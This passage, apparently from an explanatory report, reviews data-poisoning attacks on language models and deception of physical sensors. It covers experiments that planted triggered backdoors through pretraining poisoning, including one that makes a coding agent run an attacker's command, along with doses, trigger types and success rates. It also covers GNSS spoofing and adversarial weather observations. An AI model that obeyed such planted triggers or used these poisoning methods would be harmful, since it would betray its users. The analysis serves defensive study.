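But the three datasets from 2023 all appeared after the first version of the paper, and none of them had hashes. Only 0.09% to 0.24% of their images were on expired domains, though that share is likely to grow as the datasets age. Hashes also help only if the download script checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could check them. For LAION-400M the check is optional, because it also discards pictures that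 have changed for harmless reasons, and many developers would rather keep those. One setting may therefore determine whether a developer who downloads a list today is fully protected against split-view poisoning or not protected at all.

### Attempts to pollute training data

Since then, several people have openly tried to corrupt what AI systems learn. It is much harder to show that any of them has succeeded, because one would have to establish that the false data got into a model's training set and that the model learned something from it. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so a false answer may come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved rather than from its training data.

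A technology journalist spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. The journalist invented the ranking and the championship behind it, but leading chatbots were repeating the claims less than 24 hours later. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since nobody collects data, trains a large model and releases it within a day. It probably helped that no other page on the subject existed to contradict it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents the episode as evidence that a website is all it takes to poison training data.

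The same doubt applies to a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on current web pages, so the case may not show that training data was altered. AdNews also describes a Reddit forum devoted to data poisoning that gathered 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, which is a lot of potential contributors.

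The remedy depends on whether a chatbot retrieved a falsehood or learned it in training. If it retrieved a false page, the search provider can remove the page from its results, and the false answer should stop. A model that has learned the falsehood can repeat it without an internet connection, even after the page is deleted. One simple way to tell which has happened is to switch off web search and ask again.

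Propaganda sites raise the problem on a larger scale. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are meant to be collected by the software that gathers text for search engines and AI models. Chatbots have repeated claims from the network, sometimes with links to its articles. A link is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the article while answering, but it does not show whether the underlying model also learned the claim in training.

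Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, targets AI training. According to Futurism, it offers website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages for crawlers to find. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies.

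It is unclear whether this does any damage. Futurism could not tell how many website owners would join in, or how easily AI companies would filter the material out. The effect may be small because large models tolerate random errors in their training data well, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and are vulnerable mainly to errors designed for a particular effect. The web was also full of faulty code before Poison Fountain added to it. Since the project hands out its material publicly, the companies can collect samples and train a filter on them. A very large or well-disguised supply might still do harm, and not only to the companies the organisers are targeting. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage", and a university that trains a small model on a public crawl would take in the same bad code, probably with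 weaker filters.

Artists have a more limited aim. Futurism mentions software that alters images so that AI systems cannot easily copy an artist's work. The best-known tools are Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to make using pictures without permission costly by teaching the model wrong associations. The altered pictures look much the same to a person. Both tools have worked in laboratory tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have affected a commercial image generator, because developers seldom disclose which pictures they used. Checking authorisation does not stop these tools, because artists are entitled to alter their own pictures.

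The most recent warnings concern coding agents, which write programs and run them on the user's computer. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine. Their report concerns post-training, when a developer teaches a particular job to a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. A few weeks earlier, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) had planted a backdoor with the same effect by poisoning just 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first stage. Zhang used small models trained for the experiment, so the result shows that the attack is possible, not that any product contains such a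 backdoor.

Post-training data may be an easier target than pre-training data. Its datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, so one contributor's examples can make up a large part of the whole. Many are free to download from public sites where anyone can upload a dataset. An attacker who uploads and maintains a dataset doesn't need lapsed domains or well-timed edits, and the hash will still match when developers check it.

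## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

If an attack's success depends on the share of the data that the attacker controls, a small dataset is an easier target than a large one. But a model might instead learn a behaviour after training on a fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the dataset contains. A huge web crawl would then be no safer than a small dataset, and perhaps less safe, since it gives an attacker more places to plant the examples. Researchers mostly described attacks in percentages until 2025, when a large experiment suggested that a fixed number is enough. Later work has complicated that result, and the answer appears to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do.

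### What a percentage means at web scale

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models get more data.

The table converts two percentages into numbers of documents, assuming 1,680 tokens per document, the average length in the 2025 experiment. The last row illustrates web-scale training.

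| Training data | 0.1% of the data | 0.001% of the data | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 7,100 documents | 71 documents | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 documents | 1,500 documents | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million documents | 60,000 documents | 0.000004% |

An attack that needs 0.1% of the data would require getting six million documents into the largest dataset, which would take a very big operation. One patient person might manage an attack that needs only 250 documents, and those documents would make up about one in every 24 million tokens.

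### Experiments with a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison a language model's pretraining data and check whether the effect survived post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of mostly web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

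The researchers tried to teach four behaviours, each in separate models. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the preceding text (which could reveal a company's confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was preferring one product to a rival, or getting a factual comparison wrong. It had no trigger, so it would affect every user.

Three of the four attacks survived. Some poisoned models produced gibberish on every prompt that contained the trigger but were indistinguishable from clean models without it. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive. Its trigger often made their answers incoherent, but it did not make the models measurably less safe. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. The gibberish attack still clearly worked when they reduced the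 poison to 0.001% of the data.

Every model in this experiment was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The results therefore cannot show whether the share of poisoned tokens or their number mattered.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from. If an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini estimated, that would be about 0.27% of the whole dataset, but the attacker would have to edit every article.

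*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a second well-known experiment. The team replaced some of the Pile's text on 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication with misinformation written by an AI model. According to TechSpot, they first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material. The resulting models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

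The team then replaced only one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%, Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, and took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital system, calls the added risk of medical harm significant, and TechSpot reports that neither different prompts nor further training on instructions removed it. But a 4.8% increase means that the clean model also produced harmful content and the poisoned one produced slightly more, so the claim in Tangermann's headline that "the whole thing becomes compromised" is an exaggeration.

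Alber and colleagues also estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. They multiplied 2,000 by 20 because the dataset was 20 times larger, which assumes that the attack's effect depends on the share of the data that is poisoned.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

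The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is and is very high for gibberish. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

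Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size could have offset the dilution of the poison by their extra clean data. To test this, the team also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that dilution matters little, at least over a fourfold range of data.

Another set of experiments used less compute and tested a wider range of shares of poisoned data. The researchers took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the attack needed more of them when they were packed closely together. The researchers suspect that training has to adjust the model's parameters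 on poisoned data a certain number of separate times, and that closely packed examples share one adjustment.

The same pattern appeared in post-training. When researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An attacker may still find it easier to get into a small post-training dataset, but making the dataset a hundred times larger would not have protected this model.

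Souly and colleagues state two important limits of their study. The behaviours they tested were simple, and the models they poisoned during pretraining did not go through realistic post-training. When they continued training on clean text, the language switch slowly faded, at a speed that varied with how they had introduced the poison.

### A backdoor in an agent

The October 2026 study *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and six co-authors, covers both gaps. The behaviour it tested was an action, running an attacker's command on the user's computer, and the models went through full post-training before the researchers tested them.

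The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. This post-training had three stages: example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks with a reward for success. They trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training.

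One type of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary-looking text that could already be in the user's request. The researchers tested each type on about 1,000 new prompts, with 32 tries per prompt. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the command, averaged over the three seeds.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
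|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers emphasise the 32-try figures because a working agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But if an attacker reaches a thousand users once each, the single-try rate is more relevant. At that rate, about 509 attempts would succeed with ordinary text and 18 with the rare string.

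Comparing the two measures also shows that the rare string must have worked repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. Their general abilities were about the same as clean models'. A later section explains why ordinary benchmarks miss such a backdoor.

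Post-training made the backdoor more visible. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 92.0% after the example conversations, again with 32 tries. The other two stages barely changed that figure. The researchers' explanation is that a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, and that the backdoor worked more often once clean post-training had taught the model that format.

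The form of the poisoned documents mattered greatly. The results in the table came from documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent, which developers can recognise more easily, achieved only 3.2% with the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger.

The team also tried smaller doses with the largest model and the rare string, using one seed. With 32 tries per prompt, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts at a dose of 0.1%, on 0.8% at 0.01%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. With a single try, the smallest dose, 2,500 documents, had a success rate of 0.07%. The increase from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably chance, since it amounts to about six prompts.

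Like the 2024 experiment, these runs cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the dataset had a fixed size and reducing one reduced the other. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

An appendix reports further runs in which each model had a dataset suited to its size, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens. The backdoor never worked in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 0.6-billion-parameter model produced the command on 0.6% of prompts, the 1.7-billion model on 20.8%, and the 4-billion model on 0.8%. The larger the model, the smaller the poisoned share of its data. These results don't fit the idea that a backdoor takes either a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned documents, but each comes from a single run, and other runs in the study varied widely between seeds.

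### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The documents in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, while the 250 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues held 420,000. By volume of text, those 250 documents are closer to the 2,500 that had a faint effect on the agent. The agent's behaviour was also harder to learn. It had to reproduce one exact command in a format that did not appear in the poisoned documents, whereas the gibberish attack could succeed with any nonsense. The 250 figure therefore applies to a particular simple behaviour and does not establish a general threshold.

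In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and added short texts that favoured one company over a rival. These texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

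The following comparison uses their figures but is not their own. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poisoned data and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% both saw roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The models' preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, respectively, although the poisoned share differed tenfold. With ten times as many poisoned tokens for each model, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. If the share determined the effect, the smaller model should have shifted much more in both cases. Model size also differed, so this is not a clean test, but it is consistent with the 2025 result.

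A different harm does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without aiming at any particular behaviour, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share, they define the damage as

*Δ(ε)* = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

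and find that it approximately follows a power law, *Δ ≈ Cε^a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Clean training ideally brings a model to the bottom of a smooth valley, where height represents the model's error. A small share of poison, *ε*, moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to *ε*. Near the bottom, height increases with the square of that distance, so the exponent *a* should equal 2, and halving the poison should reduce the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove this for any setting that is smooth in the required sense. Their trained models gave fractional exponents, so at least one of the smoothness assumptions must fail for those models.

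The proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in language. Giving these examples less weight in training loses some of that information, while giving them full weight increases the poison's influence. The best compromise changes with *ε*, so the damage grows as a fractional power of *ε*. In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, a number *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is far more plentiful. For *q* = 3, cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage about fourfold in the first case and about 21-fold in the second. It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way.

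A plausible reason why backdoors behave differently is that a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text adds nothing that contradicts the poison. False medical claims compete with clean text on the same topics, and the Pile contained over 14 million references to the topics that Alber and colleagues chose. General corruption competes with everything else in the dataset. A project like Poison Fountain, which is meant to damage models in general, would therefore have to produce more poison as the web grows, while someone planting a single backdoor might not.

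The effect of model size is less clear. In the agent study, larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for company preferences. With 0.1% poison, about 40% of the shift survived clean instruction training in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different texts for each pair of companies and must have repeated them many times, while the agent study used hundreds of thousands of different documents. Later training may also overwrite a preference between two well-known companies more easily than a response to a trigger that it never includes.

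### Do these experiments assume too much?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that much of this research describes attacks nobody could carry out. The National Academies committee found that existing research on attacking AI systems considers attacks that need "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model", and that these are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's deployed systems. The committee also considered the benchmark datasets in this research inadequate for simulating real operations.

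The objection about access does not apply to public training data, because someone can poison a web page without access to the model. Zhang and colleagues and the agent team both assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or post-training. The committee itself notes that some attacks need no access to the model and that manipulation of open datasets can be hard to detect.

The objection that the experiments above are unrealistic is harder to answer, because in all of them the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get it past a crawler and a developer's filters first, and most of it will not get through.

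Graf and colleagues estimated what share of comments posted on web pages would reach a model's training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their texts into saved copies of pages instead of posting them. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed an open developer's filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the training data. If the attacker chose only pages with comment sections, and every site accepted the comment, about 6,300 comments would be enough.

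Automated posting could achieve that, but the estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Many sites block automated comments, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter than the one set tested. The inserted comments also averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might have no effect. Advertisements did not work because their text never reached the training data, which shows that some routes fail even when no one has defended against them.

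Commercial models also differ considerably from the models tested. The largest dataset used to test the fixed number in these studies had 260 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions. Many developers now add a stage of training on carefully chosen data between pretraining and post-training, which the agent team did not test. The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Carlini and Rando worked on the 2024, 2025 and agent experiments.

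None of these teams took an attack all the way from a public web page to a commercial model, which would be hard to do ethically. Zhang and colleagues suggest a safer test, in which developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and check which ones remain at the end.

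## How can a sensor be deceived when its network is secure?

A false sensor reading can do harm within seconds because a working system acts on readings as they arrive, whereas poisoned training data first has to get past filters and survive a long training run. As with poisoned data, the attacker doesn't need to break into a computer.

### What the signature covers

A sensor turns a physical quantity into data. In one common type of electronic thermometer, air temperature changes the electrical resistance of a small piece of metal. A circuit measures the resistance, and a chip converts it into a number, which the device can then sign, encrypt and send.

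If somebody warms the air around the thermometer from 17 to 22 degrees, the device signs a reading of 22 degrees, just as the river gauge signs wrong readings when weeds surround its float. The reading is correct for the air touching the thermometer but wrong as a measure of the weather, which is what the forecaster wanted to know.

An attacker can change what a camera sees, make a sensing element respond to something it was not designed to measure, or send a radio receiver a false signal. Some of these attacks occur mainly in laboratories, while others affect aircraft and ships every day.

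### Changing the scene

Armies have long used camouflage to fool human observers, but image-recognition models can also be fooled by changes that would not fool a person. The National Academies committee explains that a model cannot reliably tell when an input is unlike its training data, so it gives an answer anyway, and that a small change to a picture can cause the model to misclassify it.

The committee's example is a well-known experiment that Kevin Eykholt and eight co-authors published in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in positions calculated to make a classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. The classifier did so in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. To a person, the sign still looked like a vandalised stop sign.

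The researchers used their full access to the classifier to calculate the stickers' positions. The classifier was a small research model that received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. The result therefore doesn't show that stickers would send a commercial car through a junction. But the committee points out that keeping a model secret gives only partial protection, because an attack developed on a model the attacker can study may also work on a secret one.

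The clearest cases outside the laboratory are military. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres covering parked Russian bombers, and an official at US Central Command later said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tyres saved any bombers.

### Interfering with the sensing element

A microphone has a thin membrane that moves when sound reaches it. In 2020, researchers in Tokyo and Michigan reported that light can produce the same electrical signal as a spoken sentence if its brightness varies in the same pattern. They got smart speakers to accept silent commands from up to 110 metres away, even through a window. They needed a clear line of sight, very accurate aim and a device that didn't properly check who was speaking. Someone in the room might also have seen the spot of light or heard the device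 reply.

Many motion sensors contain a tiny weight on springs, and sound of the right pitch can shake it. A 2017 study led by Timothy Trippel at the University of Michigan tested 20 models of accelerometer, the type of motion sensor found in phones and fitness trackers. Sound distorted the readings of 15 models, and with 13 of them the researchers could choose the false readings. They used a loudspeaker close to a fitness tracker to add steps to its count while nobody was wearing it.

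Lidar, which many self-driving cars use, measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return. An attacker can send extra pulses that the sensor accepts as reflections from an object. In 2019, researchers made driving software from the Chinese company Baidu detect a non-existent obstacle in about 75% of attempts. But they added the false lidar points to recorded driving data, so they didn't have to keep a laser aimed at a moving car. Radio waves can similarly create false readings in other sensors by inducing a current in the wire between the sensing element and its chip.

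These are all laboratory results, and confirmed criminal uses are hard to find. The attacker usually has to be nearby, know the exact device and aim well. A burglar who can point a laser through a window can probably break in without the laser. The remedies are also mostly physical, such as a microphone cover that lets sound through but blocks light.

### False satellite signals

A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make a properly working receiver calculate a false position. Most civilian receivers cannot tell counterfeit signals from genuine ones,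 although some newer signals carry authentication.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming. According to its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), pilots usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, but spoofing may display a false position in the cockpit without any warning.

In 2013, with the owner's permission, Todd Humphreys's team from the University of Texas at Austin took a spoofing device aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The device's counterfeit GPS signals gradually took over from the real ones and made the yacht appear to drift off course. When the crew corrected the apparent error, they steered the yacht off its real course. After several corrections it was hundreds of metres from its intended track, while the chart showed it on course. The team had the advantage of being on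 board, close to the antennas.

Aircraft also broadcast their positions, through a system called ADS-B, and ships do the same through one called AIS. Neither system authenticates its messages, so an attacker could report a ship that doesn't exist. In recent incidents, however, it seems that a spoofed receiver usually gave a false position to a working transponder, which then broadcast it.

GPS interference is now routine. IATA's flight data programme, which uses aircraft recordings rather than voluntary reports, found 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Most of the increase came in 2023 and 2024. A loss of signal mainly indicates jamming, and the programme is still developing a measure for spoofing.

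Spoofing appears to be growing faster than jamming. Between 2023 and 2025, reported jamming rose 67% and reported spoofing rose 193%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but many incidents may still go unrecorded. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recorded about 6,000 spoofing incidents for 2025 and that the true number is believed to be 50 times higher. A quarter of the recorded incidents happened during approach, when an aircraft is descending to land.

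The problem is concentrated near conflicts but affects large areas. Six European countries reported almost 123,000 affected flights between January and April 2025 (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Interference in European Skies*, 2025). In April, interference affected more than 27% of the region's flights (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*). EASA (2026) listed 49 flight information regions, the blocks into which authorities divide airspace, as the main areas affected by jamming and spoofing in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. They stretch from northern Norway to Mogadishu and Bangkok.

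EASA's method for finding these regions shows why spoofing is hard to count. Each aircraft broadcasts a score for the precision of its position, and many low scores in one area suggest jamming. But a spoofed receiver may report a false position with a high score, so EASA also looks for aircraft that appear to move at impossible speeds. That check would catch a sudden jump across a country, but probably not a slow drift like the yacht's.

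Aircraft use satellite positions and times for much more than the map in the cockpit. Spoofing can set off a false alarm that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and pilots may respond with a steep climb that air traffic control doesn't expect. According to IATA, the receiver often takes more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) reports that severe interference has also affected the flights that check the calibration of ground-based radio beacons, which pilots need as a backup when satellite navigation fails. The plan assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

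At sea, the worst recent episode came during the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. In an advisory of 11 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred vessels and other maritime assets (JMIC, 2026). Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that tracking maps showed ships sailing towards the strait in long straight lines that they had never followed. Windward, a maritime data company, found ships whose reported positions were at airports and a nuclear power plant.

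Software may act on a false position that a person would easily recognize as an error, such as a ship at an airport. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* warns that false positions can have regulatory and commercial consequences when automated compliance systems interpret them. For example, a ship that appears to have entered a sanctioned port might lose its insurance until someone corrects the error.

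In May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and said that ship position reports had become more reliable since mid-March, but in August it still reported recurring interference in the Gulf.

### Tampering with public sensors

Weather stations and rain gauges have to stand in the open, often unattended, and their readings can be worth a lot of money.

In the best-documented case, two farmers and others covered or damaged rain gauges in south-east Colorado between July 2016 and June 2017, creating false records of low rainfall, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado (*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*). US crop insurance can pay farmers when less rain falls than usual. Some of the gauges belonged to the US weather agency. Both farmers pleaded guilty, received prison terms of two and six months, and agreed to pay over $6.5 million in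 total.

The farmers' method produced believable data because a covered gauge records little or no rain, as a working gauge does in dry weather.

Suspected tampering with a weather station in Paris was much easier to notice. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity fell sharply. The station had recorded a similar jump on 6 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used this station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. Bets for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and one trader won more than $21,000 on 15 April.

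Users of a French weather forum spotted the anomaly, as did a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance that pays out under particular weather conditions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online speculated that somebody had held a heat source near the sensor. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint about tampering, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" in a statement to DL News. This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't establish who was responsible or whether the winning traders were involved.

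The complaint concerned tampering with "an automated data processing system", although the suspected method did not involve breaking into a computer. The same station provides data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, so someone who only wanted to win a bet could have endangered aircraft.

Traffic data from phones can be manipulated in a different way. In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of a walk through the city with a handcart containing 99 phones, all running Google Maps. The map showed a traffic jam on streets that were almost empty. Google responded that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet recognize travel by wagon.

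Every phone in the cart reported its position and speed correctly. The error came from assuming that 99 slow phones meant a street full of slow cars. Checking the phones' software through attestation would not have exposed the deception, since all the phones were real. The deception was probably easier because there were few drivers on those streets whose phones would have shown normal speeds.

### Small changes to weather observations

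A five-degree jump in 12 minutes stands out. Much smaller changes spread over many readings could be harder to notice, and might do more damage if the readings go into an AI forecasting model.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck tested this on GenCast, a Google model they considered the best weather forecaster available. GenCast uses grids covering the whole planet rather than raw readings. Weather agencies make these grids through data assimilation, which combines new observations from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft and balances them against a short-term forecast made from earlier observations. GenCast takes the two most recent grids, predicts the next one, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

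The researchers searched for a pattern of small changes to the grids that would produce a chosen forecast two days later. The changes to each variable, such as temperature, had to average zero, so the researchers couldn't just raise the temperature everywhere in the data. They also limited the added noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the short-term forecast's error. They estimated that an attacker who controlled one average weather satellite could add more noise than that.

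The attack was tried on 100 populated places, each on a random date in 2022. Extreme weather here means a departure from normal beyond the 99th percentile of yearly extremes.

| Forecast | Noise needed for false extreme weather | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
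| Rain or snow over 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

An extra 30.7 metres per second is roughly the difference between a calm day and a hurricane.

The attack could also hide real storms. In a simulation of Hurricane Katrina, it moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans. In another, it removed from the forecast the rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to South Asia in 2020, and plausibly showed the storm weakening at sea. A third simulation, of the European heat wave of 2006, was less convincing because the altered forecast showed temperatures of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question. The researchers think an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

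Imgrund and colleagues summarise the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. The experiments limited the size of the added noise, but allowed a tiny change to every one of the over five million values in a grid. The summary could be misread as meaning that one reading in a thousand was false and the rest were untouched.

The detection figures assume that the defender knows exactly how much natural noise to expect, which no weather agency does. Under the same assumption, the test caught two older attack methods far more often, in most cases over 95% of the time. But the test only checked for an increase in total noise, so one that checked for suspicious patterns might do better.

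The researchers changed the finished grid, which is the biggest difference between their experiment and a real attack. A real attacker would have to change a satellite's readings and predict how assimilation would blend them with readings from other sources. The attacker would also need the model's internal parameters, which are public for many leading weather models, and would have to keep up the deception as new observations and forecasts arrived. The researchers therefore have governments in mind rather than ordinary criminals, and a government that already operates a weather satellite wouldn't have to break into it.

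The weakness probably extends beyond one attack method. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and also found that small changes to a model's starting conditions could steer its forecast towards a chosen result. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a working forecasting service.

### How false readings become training data

If an operator retrains on stored readings, a reading that misled the system once can affect every forecast the new version makes.

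What the new version learns depends on which measurement was false. Suppose 40 millimetres of rain fall and a river floods, but somebody has covered the rain gauge, so the archive shows 2 millimetres of rain followed by a flood. A model trained on enough such records may issue flood warnings after light rain, or learn to ignore that gauge. If somebody tampers with the river gauge instead, the archive shows heavy rain and a low river. The model may then fail to predict the next flood, even after somebody repairs the gauge. Testing may not reveal this if the test records come from the same river gauge, because the model's predictions will match the false levels.

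Slow tampering is especially hard to handle for an operator who retrains to keep up with data drift, because the readings may not show whether a gradual change came from the river or an attacker. The National Academies committee recommends separating training data from operational networks, which limits the damage if an intruder gets into one of them. It acknowledges that this makes it harder to update models quickly from operational data. Separation also doesn't protect against false readings that were archived as normal.

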